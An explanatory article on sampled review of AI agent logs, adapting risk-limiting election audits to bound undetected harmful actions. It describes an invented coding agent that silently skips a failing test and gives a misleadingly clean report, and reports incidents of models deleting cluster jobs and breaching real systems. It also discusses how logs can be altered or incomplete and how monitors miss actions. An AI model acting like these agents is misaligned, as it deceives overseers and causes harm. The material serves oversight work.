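# How much sampled review bounds the rate of undetected harmful actions by AI agents

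## Agents, logs and the quantities a review can bound

Sampled review is a way to check AI agents' work when nobody can read all of it. Reviewers examine a random sample of the agents' records and use what they find to work out how much harmful activity the unread records could still contain. Financial auditors examine accounts this way, and election officials in many US states check machine vote counts by hand-counting some of the ballots. A sampled review of agents produces an upper limit on harmful activity, with a stated chance that the limit is too low. The meaning of that limit depends on exactly which quantity it applies to.

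### Agents and the records they leave

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers build agents by combining a general-purpose model with tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. Users then set the goal, often in ordinary language. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works through many steps with uncertain outcomes, under little or no human oversight. Records of an agent's actions are therefore important, because no person watches most of the work.

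An *action* is a step, usually a tool call, in which an agent affects something outside the model. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, an ordinary program executes it and returns the result, and the model continues. A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, from the task to the last action. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, treats it as an ordered sequence of user requests, tool calls, tool results and agent replies. Companies keep many trajectories in a *log*. The logging scheme that *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) adopts also includes the agent's reasoning and plans, and the data it exchanged with outside resources.

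Here is an invented case. A company asks a coding agent to shorten the nightly build of its billing software, the automatic process that assembles the program and tests it. One of the company's written rules forbids agents to disable a test without reporting it. The log shows six actions:

1. Run the build. Result: 14 minutes, all 212 tests pass.
2. Edit the build settings so that the build reuses earlier work.
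3. Run the build. Result: 6 minutes, one test fails. That test checks that the software never pays a refund twice.
4. Edit the test file so that the build skips the refund test.
5. Run the build. Result: 6 minutes, 211 tests pass, one skipped.
6. Submit the changes to the company's main code.

The agent's closing reply reports a build time of 6 minutes, down from 14, and no failing tests. Both statements are true, but action 4 broke the rule, and someone who read only the reply would miss that. Someone who saw only action 4 might dismiss it, since engineers often skip tests for good reasons. To settle the matter, a reviewer also needs to see the failure before action 4 and the agent's silence afterward. *AgentCanary* likewise argues for keeping the whole trajectory because a reply alone hides what the agent did.

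A *harmful action* is one that a fully informed reviewer would judge to break a written standard. The company must finalize that standard before anyone draws the sample, because otherwise a reviewer who dislikes a finding could change the standard to exclude it. An action can be harmful in this sense without causing damage, so the refund example counts even if the code was fine.

A log can also have gaps, and a sample from it cannot support conclusions about the missing actions. For example, agents sometimes write and run small helper scripts, and a trajectory may omit what those scripts did, by accident or otherwise. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that observes execution from outside the agent's process to capture such steps.

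### Monitors and human review

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that a single long task can produce a trajectory of more than a hundred thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A large AI company may have tens of thousands of agents running at once. As a result, people at such companies read less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

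*Monitors* do most of the reading instead. A monitor is an AI model that scores or flags logged activity, usually before any person sees it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the usual arrangement, in which monitors go through transcripts (another word for trajectories) after the agent has acted, and human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond. Here, *reviewer* means whoever gives the verdict that counts as the finding.

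Flagged actions may pass through further filters before a reviewer judges them, and those filters can also drop harmful actions. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report by the AI developer Anthropic on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs on a shared cluster. A monitor flagged both incidents, but neither made it through the rest of the pipeline, probably because a later filter focused on more serious dangers. It makes sense to count a harmful action as detected only when a reviewer has seen it and recognised it as harmful, so both incidents count as undetected.

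### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a company's agents take N actions in a month, of which H are harmful, and U of those harmful actions go undetected. People who ask "how bad was it?" may have any of these in mind:

- the **rate** of harmful actions among all actions, H/N;
- the **share that escapes detection**, U/H;
- the **number left undetected**, U, which equals the number of actions times the rate times the share that escapes;
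- the **harm** those U actions do, in money or some other unit.

Three invented companies show how far these can come apart.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the month | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful actions | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Rate | 0.01% | 2% | 0.001% |
| Share that escapes detection | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| Number left undetected | 900 | 20 | 1 |
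| Harm from undetected actions | $90,000 | $2,000 | $5,000,000 |

Company B's agents break the rules 200 times as often as Company A's, yet A ends the month with 45 times as many undetected harmful actions because it has far more traffic and much weaker detection. Company C has the lowest rate and the lowest number, but it has by far the worst month because its one undetected harmful action wiped a customer's database.

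A situation like Company C's has occurred in practice. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had broken into real systems at three organisations, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment open to the internet. The rate per run is tiny, but the break-ins would still have been serious for the three organisations.

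Each quantity needs different evidence. To measure the share of harmful actions that escape, a company can run *seeded tests*, secretly placing known harmful examples among real items and counting how many get through. Pistillo and colleagues propose reporting a miss rate, the share of seeded flaws that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. Published figures are less complete. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how often the later filters pass those transcripts on to a person. Even an exact share wouldn't give the number of harmful actions that escape, since one in ten could be one action or ten thousand, depending on how many there were in total.

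Reviewing a random sample of the log puts an upper bound on the rate of harmful actions. Multiplying that bound by the number of actions gives an upper bound on the number of harmful actions, and therefore on the number that went undetected. The main attraction of sampled review is that this bound holds however poor the monitors are, though it does depend on reviewers recognising harmful actions. Bounding the total harm also requires knowing how much damage a single action can do.

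### What a random sample can support

In random sampling, a chance procedure selects the items, and reviewers know each item's probability of selection beforehand. Reviewing only the items that monitors flagged is not random sampling. Those items were selected because they looked suspicious, so the proportion of them that is harmful is no guide to the rest of the log. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that human review of the traffic that automated classifiers had not flagged was impractical at scale and raised privacy concerns. Random sampling makes this review more practical because people read only a small part of that traffic, but it may not ease the privacy concerns.

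One partial example is Anthropic's check of its automated scorers for Mythos Preview. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, and they picked a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on the scores. They saw few important misses. This is reassuring, but it can't be converted into an upper bound without a count of the randomly drawn transcripts and the findings among them, since text searches are not random.

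The people in charge of the review fix two numbers before they draw the sample. The *tolerated rate* is the rate of harmful actions above which they want the review to rule out any true rate, say 0.1%. The *risk limit*, written α, is the largest chance they will accept that the review gives assurance when the true rate is above the tolerated rate. The term comes from election audits. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) defines an audit as having risk limit α if, whenever the reported outcome is wrong, the audit leads to its correction with probability at least 1 − α. The *confidence level* is one minus the risk limit, so a 5% risk limit corresponds to 95% confidence.

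The *upper bound*, calculated after the review, is the highest rate of harmful actions still compatible with the sample at the stated confidence. At 95% confidence, a rate is ruled out if, at that rate, no more than 5% of random samples would contain as few harmful actions as the actual one. Suppose reviewers draw 3,000 actions at random from a very large log and find none harmful. If the true rate were 0.2%, only about one such sample in 400 would contain no harmful actions, so 0.2% is ruled out. At 0.1%, about one in 20 would, which is just enough to rule out that rate too. At 0.05%, more than a fifth would, so that rate can't be ruled out. The upper bound is therefore about 0.1%.

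### "95% confident the rate is below 0.1%"

The 95% in this sentence describes the method. If the true rate is 0.1% or higher, at most one random sample in twenty will lead the reviewers to make the statement. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, criticised a US bill that referred to a 95 percent chance that the reported outcome would agree with a full recount. They objected that the outcome either agrees or does not, and that the "probability is only in the audit sample." Likewise, the log for a given month has a fixed rate of harmful actions, and only the sample drawn from it is random.

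So the sentence does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, although nearly everyone reads it that way. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces this mistake to confusing what is known before seeing the data with what is known after. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that giving a probability for the rate itself also requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption about how likely the various rates were before seeing the data.

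The gap between the two readings can be large. Suppose 1,000 companies each run the 3,000-action review. The true rate is exactly 0.1% at 900 of them, and the other 100 have no harmful actions. All of the 100 draw a clean sample, and about 45 of the 900 draw one by luck. Of the 145 companies that then announce 95% confidence, 45 are wrong, or 31%. If instead 100 companies have the 0.1% rate and 900 have no harmful actions, only about 5 of 905 announcements are wrong. The risk limit is 5% in both cases, but the prior differs, and hardly anyone has good figures for the prior for a new kind of agent.

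Training does not prevent this misreading. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, mostly researchers, students and clinicians. One of these studies gave 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. One of the statements used the stock phrase "We can be 95% confident that". Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire. A company that publishes such a sentence would do better to include the sample size, the method of selection and the number of harmful actions found.

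The true rate may be anywhere under the bound, including zero. A rate just below 0.1% still allows nearly 10,000 harmful actions among ten million. The bound doesn't apply to next month's log, which is a different population and may come from a newer model. The 5% covers only the chance of an unrepresentative sample, not the chance that a reviewer looks at a harmful action and passes it.

### Why "we check 5%" is not a statement about risk

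Companies and officials often describe their checking by a percentage, but the same percentage can give very different bounds on the rate of harmful actions. If a reviewer checks a random 5% of a log of 1,000 actions and all 50 are clean, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 5.6%. If the log has a million actions and all 50,000 in the sample are clean, the upper bound is about 0.006%, smaller by a factor of nearly a thousand.

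A 5% sample with no harmful actions in it limits the number that the whole log could contain, to just under 60 in both logs. Whether that many is tolerable depends on what the actions are, and a single catastrophic action would have a 95% chance of falling outside the sample. These calculations also assume that the sample was drawn at random and that no harmful actions were found in it, and the claim "we check 5%" includes neither fact.

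Election auditors debated fixed-percentage sampling years ago. Hall and colleagues concluded that audits of a fixed percentage of precincts or machines, which most state audit laws then prescribed, generally do not control risk at all. Their own four pilot audits in California in 2008 all had a risk limit of 25%, yet the share of ballots that officials counted by hand ranged from 3% to 74%. In Marin County, officials counted 3,347 of 121,295 ballots in one contest and 4,336 of 6,157 in another. The methods differed somewhat, but so did the margins of victory, which were 19.1% in the large contest and 5.1% in the small one, and a narrow margin takes more evidence to confirm. A fixed percentage ignores the margin, so such audits "often count fewer or more ballots than necessary", according to the election-audit guide *Best Practices*. As in the pilots, reviewers of agent logs should first choose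 the tolerated rate and the risk limit, then use them to determine the sample size and hence the percentage reviewed.

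## How risk-limiting audits work and what they would need from agent logs

Election auditors were slow to start with a risk limit and use it to determine the sample size. Since 1965, California law has required each county to hand-count the ballots from a random 1% of its precincts (voting districts), whatever the margin. Statisticians who tried to improve on flat percentages mostly calculated how large a sample must be to have a good chance of containing at least one error, if there are enough errors to change the winner. But a hand count usually finds a miscounted vote or two. Officials could then add a few precincts or recount everything, but they had no rule for when it was safe to stop.

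Stark proposed a stopping rule in *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits* (2008). Hall and colleagues, including Stark, first used it in a live election in Marin County, California, in February 2008. Colorado ran the first coordinated statewide risk-limiting audits in November 2017, according to *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues, 2018).

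### The procedure

The audit starts from a reported outcome, which is a machine count with a winner and a subtotal for every precinct. Officials publish the subtotals before anyone draws the sample. Their *null hypothesis*, the assumption that a statistical test tries to refute, is that the reported winner did not really win. With this starting assumption, which Stark chose, weak evidence leads to more counting. If officials instead assumed the outcome was right and looked for evidence against it, they would accept the outcome after a tiny sample with no errors.

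To make this testable, call the reported margin M, in votes. In a contest between two candidates, let e be the most by which miscounting in one precinct could have inflated the margin:

e = extra votes credited to the reported winner + votes missed for the reported loser

Let E be the sum of e over all precincts. If E is smaller than M, the reported winner must have won, so the audit tests the hypothesis that E is at least M and tries to refute it. Suppose the machines report 1,000 votes to 500, a margin of 500. If they misread 250 of the loser's votes as votes for the winner, the candidates actually tied, and E is 250 + 250 = 500. If they instead overlooked 500 ballots for the loser, the candidates also tied, and E is again 500.

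The audit then runs as follows:

1. Officials choose the risk limit α and an initial sample size n. For each precinct they also work out the largest error it could possibly contain.
2. They draw n of the N precincts at random.
3. They count the paper ballots in those precincts by hand, compare the results with the published subtotals, and note the largest error, t.
4. They calculate the *P-value*: the highest chance, over every way of spreading the error that could make the outcome wrong, that a sample would show no error larger than t.
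5. If the P-value is below the threshold for that round, they confirm the outcome and stop. Otherwise they draw more precincts and repeat steps 3 to 5. If they run out of precincts, they have counted everything by hand, and the hand count decides the winner.

The thresholds for successive rounds (α/2, then α/4 and so on) add up to no more than α, because the audit could confirm a wrong outcome at any round.

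For step 4, Stark's formula is

P = C(q, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and q is the largest number of precincts that could have errors no bigger than t while E still reached M. Take an invented contest with 100 precincts, a margin of 500 votes and room for at most 50 votes of error in each precinct. If the sample contains no errors at all, a wrong outcome would need at least 10 bad precincts elsewhere, so q is 90. A random 25 precincts would miss all 10 with probability 4.8%. Officials who had planned a single round at a 5% risk limit could stop there.

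The same formula applies to a review of agent actions, with actions in place of precincts, at most one error per action, and the tolerated number of harmful actions, K, as the margin. For a clean sample, P becomes C(N − K, n) / C(N, n). With a million actions, K = 1,000 and a sample of 3,000, P is just under 5%, so a clean sample rules out a harmful action rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence.

The sample can confirm an outcome, but only a full hand count may replace it. Hall and colleagues explain that changing a result on statistical grounds alone could turn a correct outcome into a wrong one.

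### Marin County, February 2008

Measure A was a school tax that needed a two-thirds majority. The machines counted 1,661 votes against and 4,216 in favour, 298 more than the measure needed to pass. The ballots were divided into 18 batches by precinct and voting method.

Hall and colleagues left two batches out of the draw and assumed that both contained the largest possible errors. One held the provisional ballots, whose results came in late, and the other came from a precinct with six registered voters. Errors in these two could have accounted for up to 195 votes of the margin, which left 103. Any one of the other 16 batches could have held an error that large, so a single bad batch was enough to make the outcome wrong. But if none of the 16 was off by more than 4 votes, their combined error was at most 64 votes, less than the remaining 103, so a wrong outcome required at least one batch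 with an error above 4 votes.

The team rolled a ten-sided die to pick six of the eight polling-place batches and six of the eight postal batches. The chance of missing a single bad batch was C(7, 6) / C(8, 6) = 7/28, or 25%, which was the risk limit. None of the 12 batches was off by more than 4 votes, so the audit stopped. The protocol required a full hand count if the team could not confirm the result at this stage. Counting the 4,336 ballots took a day and three quarters and cost $1,501, or about 35 cents per ballot, not including the statistician's time.

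### What the guarantee rests on

The Marin calculation would have been invalid if someone had altered the paper ballots or if a box of ballots had been missing from the list. The table gives five conditions that the guarantee depends on and describes how each usually stands in an agent log.

| Condition | Election | Agent log |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted record | Paper ballots that voters could check, in guarded storage | Files that the agent's own software writes, and that the agent may be able to change |
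| A complete list to draw from | A list of ballot containers, which officials check against the number of voters | Often nothing except the log itself |
| A known largest error per item | At most two votes of margin per ballot | At most one harmful action per action, but no ceiling on the damage |
| Items fixed before the draw | Voting has ended | The agent is still working |
| A full count that corrects the outcome | The hand count replaces the reported result | A full reading finds harmful actions but does not undo them |

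Only one condition of risk-limiting audits, the ceiling on the number of errors, applies to agent logs without extra work. A company can meet some of the other conditions by changing how it keeps logs and when it lets actions take effect.

### Logs the agent can write to

Election officials run a separate *compliance audit* to check that the paper ballots are intact and that nobody has added, lost or swapped any. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) calls a risk-limiting audit "mere theater" if there is no strong evidence of this.

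Most agent logs would fail such a check. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks in *Hearsay*. In every one, the *harness*, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, is also the only program that writes the log, and an outsider cannot check the log without trusting the harness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also reports that most agents use a simple log file that malicious tools or add-on skills can overwrite.

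A common remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint of the previous one so that later changes can be detected. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness and then made the harness write false records in 28 runs. The chain passed verification in all 28 because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them. Human readers did not do much better. By majority vote, they flagged 37% of records with one alteration and 10% of unaltered records, though the researchers had deliberately made the alterations hard to spot.

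Keeping a second record outside the harness worked far better. Dai and colleagues separately logged the traffic between harness and model, then compared the two records. They caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. A company can do the same, but it has to start before the period it wants to review, because it can't create an independent record afterwards.

### Actions nobody logged

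Election auditors use a *ballot manifest*, which lists the containers of ballots and the number of ballots in each, to choose which ballots to sample. A ballot missing from the manifest cannot be selected. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) warns against deriving the manifest from the equipment that produces the vote records. If officials did that, one fault could remove a ballot from both.

An agent's log often serves as both record and list. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a constructed case in which an agent's signed log passes verification and contains three external emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if a forbidden action could have happened without changing any independently written record,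 no sound procedure can conclude that the agent kept to its policy.

The list that an audit samples from has to be very accurate. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) gives examples in which standard audits no longer limit risk once errors in the manifest (the list of ballots) are about as large as the margin. For a log of a million actions and a tolerated rate of 0.1%, the equivalent of the margin is 1,000 actions, and a log that is 99.9% complete could omit that many harmful ones.

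The frequency of such gaps in logs is uncertain. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out tool calls that the model had requested in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The harness had refused to run those calls, so no action was missing from the logs. But the logs looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had a second record of the runs. Of 365 unaltered logs from several harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

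One way to prevent gaps is to log each action before it runs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which the infrastructure must write an entry to an append-only store before an action can run, so every action that passes through this checkpoint has an entry. However, a helper script may take many further actions once it is running, and the checkpoint covers those only if they pass through it too.

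### Harm with no known ceiling

A misread ballot can shift the margin between two candidates by at most two votes, which happens when a vote for the loser is counted for the winner. Without such a limit, one unexamined item could contain enough error to change the outcome. Stark notes that if any number of ballots could go astray in a precinct, the error there has no finite bound.

Hall and colleagues found no basis for the assumption, made in several US laws and bills, that no more than about 20% of the votes in a batch could be wrong. They pointed to Humboldt County, California, where a voting system had silently dropped all 197 ballots in a batch.

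For agents, the answer depends on what the company wants to bound. A *count bound* limits the number of harmful actions, so each action has a ceiling of one. A *harm-weighted bound* limits the total damage, and the damage from each action has no ceiling unless something outside the review imposes one, such as a spending limit on the agent's account. If a single deletion could cost $5 million, a sample of 3,000 actions with no harmful actions in it is very weak evidence about the month's total losses.

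### An agent that goes on acting

Officials draw their sample after voting has ended. The order matters because anyone who could alter ballots after seeing the draw could make the selected ones look correct and leave the rest as they were.

A company can do something similar by closing the log at the end of each month, copying it to storage that the agent can't reach, and only then drawing the sample. A hash chain can show that nobody has changed the copy since the company sealed it. The draw must also be unpredictable, which matters more when an agent knows about the review.

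The bound still covers only the closed month, and agents that take a million actions a month will take more than 230,000 during a week-long review.

### Missing entries as worst cases

A log with gaps can still support an upper bound on the rate of undetected harmful actions if the company knows how large the gaps could be. Bañuelos and Stark solved the equivalent problem for elections. Auditors first find an upper bound on the number of ballots cast, for instance from polling book signatures. They then draw random numbers between 1 and that bound and use the manifest to look up the matching ballots. If they can't find a ballot, they record an imaginary one with the worst possible contents. In audits that only examine the drawn ballots, this is a vote for every losing candidate. Bañuelos and Stark prove that the true risk then stays within the risk limit, even if nobody knows how many ballots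 are missing.

The simplest version for agents is to count every missing entry as a harmful action. Suppose a gateway outside the agent's control counts 1,000,000 actions in a month, but the log has only 999,000 entries. Reviewers draw 3,000 of those entries and find no harmful actions, so at 95% confidence the rate among the logged actions is at most about 0.1%. For the whole month:

upper bound = (999,000 × 0.1% + 1,000) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.2%

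The 1,000 missing entries add 0.1 percentage points to the upper bound. Even if reviewers read all the other 999,000 entries and found no harmful actions, the bound would still be 0.1%. A company with a tolerated rate of 0.1% would therefore have to read all 999,000 and find no harmful actions before it could give assurance.

Although crashes and full disks probably explain most gaps in the log, the company can't assume that the missing actions resemble the logged ones, because whatever caused a harmful action may also have removed its entry.

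Bañuelos and Stark consider it unnecessarily conservative to assume the worst about every missing ballot, because auditors could assume it only about the missing ballots they draw. In this example, though, their procedure would usually give a looser bound. Of 3,000 random numbers between 1 and 1,000,000, about three would fall on missing entries, and counting those three as harmful actions gives an upper bound of about 0.26%. Counting all the missing entries as harmful works better here because the company knows exactly how many there are. Their procedure is more useful when reviewers discover gaps only as they open the records.

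Both methods need a trustworthy upper bound on the total, and Bañuelos and Stark doubt that any method could work without one. A mail gateway can provide this bound for emails, but counting calls to the model doesn't bound actions in general, because a single call can start a script that sends thousands of requests.

Financial auditors follow a similar rule. If an auditor can't test a selected item, even by suitable alternative means, the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, requires them to treat it as a misstatement or as a failure of the control under test. Older US guidance from the PCAOB, which oversees the audits of listed companies, allowed auditors to leave such an item unexamined if counting it as misstated would not change their conclusion. Otherwise they had to consider other ways of checking it. For a missing log entry, they could check the receiving server or the edited file.

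Zhao and colleagues treat a lost record differently. In their constructed case, the approval log for one email has disappeared. They argue that reporting a violation would be an error, because the approval may have existed, and that the right verdict is "undecidable". The two approaches are compatible because they serve different purposes. A company calculating an upper bound should count the email as harmful, but it shouldn't claim that the agent broke the rule.

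### What can replace the full hand count

A risk-limiting audit takes place before officials certify the result, so a full hand count can still correct a wrong outcome. Most agent actions take effect at once, so the recipient already has a harmful email by the time a reviewer reads about it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible.

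The closest substitute is a complete review of the period. If reviewers recognise every harmful action, this gives the true number, just as a hand count gives the true vote. However, the review doesn't correct the outcome as a hand count can, and it may cost too much. At Marin's 35 cents per ballot, reading a million actions would cost $350,000, and an action usually takes longer to judge than a ballot. Complete review is more realistic for shorter periods. At one minute per action, eight people could read 20,000 actions in a little over a week.

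A strict rule would also send many acceptable logs to complete review. If the true rate were 0.05%, half the tolerated rate of 0.1%, about 78% of random samples of 3,000 actions would still contain at least one harmful action. It therefore makes sense to enlarge the sample first, as Stark does, with thresholds that account for repeated testing.

Companies can also respond without reading everything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back staged actions. It also recommends a limit on each reviewer's workload, beyond which the company must slow the work, pause less important agents or add reviewers. This limit would matter in an escalation, when the amount of reading could rise a hundredfold.

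Suspending an agent prevents it from doing further harm, but doesn't reveal or repair any harm it has already done. Rollback repairs whatever the company can restore. It can reverse a week of file edits without anyone working out which were harmful, though this also removes the week's good work. It can't recall a sent email or make leaked data private again.

Staging, which holds changes until the review is over, comes closest to the original guarantee. Suppose changes from the coding agent that skipped the refund test wait in a queue until the week's review is finished. A failed sample can then trigger a complete review of the queue, and the company can reject the untested change before any customer uses the software. The delay is a drawback, and it rules out staging for work that has to happen immediately.

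*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proposes escalating individual decisions instead of a whole period. Its methods use a confidence score (any signal of how trustworthy an AI output is) to decide which outputs go to an expert, and they keep the fraction of AI errors that go unaudited below a chosen threshold. This avoids the full count but bounds a different quantity from the rate of harmful actions in a log.

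The company has to commit to how it will respond to a bad sample before it draws one. Hall and colleagues criticised audit laws that let officials find large errors and then stop. Tennessee's law, for example, required one extra round of counting, after which officials could choose whether to count more. If a company can react to a bad sample by drawing a fresh one and reporting only that, the risk limit no longer holds. With a binding rule, it can promise that if the true rate is above the tolerated rate, then with probability at least 1 − α it will escalate instead of giving assurance. The election guarantee is stronger because escalation there also corrects the error.

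### Audit risk in accounting

Financial auditors often fit their sample into a wider calculation of *audit risk*, the chance that they approve accounts containing a serious misstatement:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it.

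For agents, the monitors would be part of the company's own checks, and the sampled review would be the auditor's work. Suppose a company puts the inherent risk of an excessive rate at 50% and the control risk at 20%. It can then accept a detection risk of 50% and still keep the overall risk at 5%. A clean sample of about 700 actions achieves that at a tolerated rate of 0.1%, compared with 3,000 for a detection risk of 5%.

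The saving depends entirely on the two estimates. If the monitors catch nothing, the overall risk is 25%. The inherent risk is a prior, with little evidence behind it for a new agent. A risk-limiting audit in effect sets both factors at 100%. Until a company has measured how well its monitors work and has a track record for the agent, it should do the same and make the sample large enough to meet the 5% limit on its own.

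## How many actions must be reviewed

If a reviewer finds no harmful actions in a sample of 3,000, that rules out a harmful action rate of 0.1% or more at 95% confidence. The same reasoning gives the sample size for any other tolerated rate and risk limit. It assumes *simple random sampling*, in which every possible set of n actions from the log has the same chance of selection, and a reviewer who recognises every harmful action in the sample. Real reviewers miss some, so they need larger samples than those given below.

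### Clean samples and the rule of three

Suppose a fraction p of the actions in a very large log are harmful. A randomly drawn action is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n actions in a sample are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean sample rules out the rate p if this probability is no larger than the risk limit:

(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

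n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For a tolerated rate of 1% and a risk limit of 5%, reviewers must check 299 actions and find none harmful. This number is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07, rounded up.

| Tolerated rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | 2.3 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

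Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more reviews, but a tolerated rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. At one minute per action, the reviews in the 95% column take between five hours and 50,000 hours, which is about 28 years of full-time work for one person.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. The required sample is therefore about 3/p, and the upper bound after n clean reviews is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. Aslam, Popa and Rivest explain in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit* that the sample should be large enough that you would expect it to contain three bad items if they occurred at the rate you want to rule out.

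Doctors have long used the rule to bound the risk of complications that have not happened yet. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%. The more familiar method, an observed rate plus or minus a margin of error, doesn't work when reviewers find no harmful actions, because the observed rate and its estimated margin are both zero. It would put the upper bound at zero after a single clean action. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that such approximations can't be applied when no adverse events occur.

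The rule also works badly when people combine several bounds. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this compounds the pessimism. Suppose a company runs ten agents with equal traffic, reviews 3,000 actions from each, and finds no harmful ones. Averaging the ten bounds gives 0.1% for the whole company. Pooling the 30,000 actions gives 0.01%, which is a valid 95% bound on the overall rate.

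### When reviewers find harmful actions

A sample with a few harmful actions in it still supports an upper bound, only a higher one. The standard exact method is due to Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. If reviewers find x harmful actions among n, the upper bound is the rate p at which a sample would contain x or fewer with probability exactly α:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summing over i from 0 to x

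When x = 0, the equation reduces to (1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n). *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for checking control policies that an AI system learned by trial and error, uses this formula to show that 45 test runs without a failure rule out a failure rate of 5% or higher at 90% confidence.

For large samples and low rates, the equation depends only on λ = np, the expected number of harmful actions in the sample. With one finding, it becomes e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05, which gives λ = 4.74 and an upper bound of about 4.74/n. The table also gives the sample size needed to rule out a rate of 0.1%, and the chance that agents with a true rate of 0.02% would pass.

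| Harmful actions found | Upper bound at 95% | Reviews needed to rule out 0.1% | Chance of finding no more than this if the true rate is 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | about 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4.74/n | about 4,740 | 75% |
| 2 | 6.30/n | about 6,290 | 87% |
| 3 | 7.75/n | about 7,750 | 93% |

The last column is a reason not to plan for the smallest sample. Agents that break the rules at a fifth of the tolerated rate would fail a 3,000-action review almost half the time. They would pass 93% of the time if reviewers checked 7,750 actions and accepted up to three findings, with the same 5% risk limit.

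The company has to pick one row before it draws the sample. If reviewers read 2,995 actions, find one harmful action and only then extend the sample to 4,742, an excessive rate has two chances to pass the review. At a true rate of 0.1%, this raises the chance of wrongly giving assurance to about 7.6%.

### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The formula for a clean sample does not depend on the size of the log. Aslam and colleagues compare the log to sand in which a small fraction of the grains are black. A handful from a cup or a beach is enough to find a black grain if the sand is well mixed.

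Log size does matter when the sample is a large part of the log, because reviewers don't draw the same action twice. Each harmless action they remove leaves a higher proportion of harmful ones behind. Let the log have N actions, of which D are harmful. The first draw misses them all with probability (N − D)/N, the second with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying the n terms gives the *hypergeometric* probability of a clean sample:

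C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

This is the election auditors' formula from the previous section. If ten of 1,000 actions are harmful, a random sample of 257 would miss all ten with probability 5.05%, and a sample of 258 with probability 4.98%. If more than ten were harmful, missing them all would be even less likely. So 258 clean reviews are enough to rule out ten or more harmful actions among 1,000 with 95% confidence, compared with 299 for a 1% rate in an unlimited log.

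Aslam and colleagues wanted a version that election officials could work out on a pocket calculator:

n = (N − (D − 1)/2) × (1 − α^(1/D)), rounded up

They proved that the formula never gives too small a sample and that, for any confidence level up to 99.75%, it gives at most three more actions than needed. For the example above, it gives 257.7, which rounds up to 258.

Here are the samples needed to rule out a 1% rate at 95% confidence in logs of different sizes:

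| Actions in the log | Reviews needed | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 95% |
| 500 | 225 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 0.03% |

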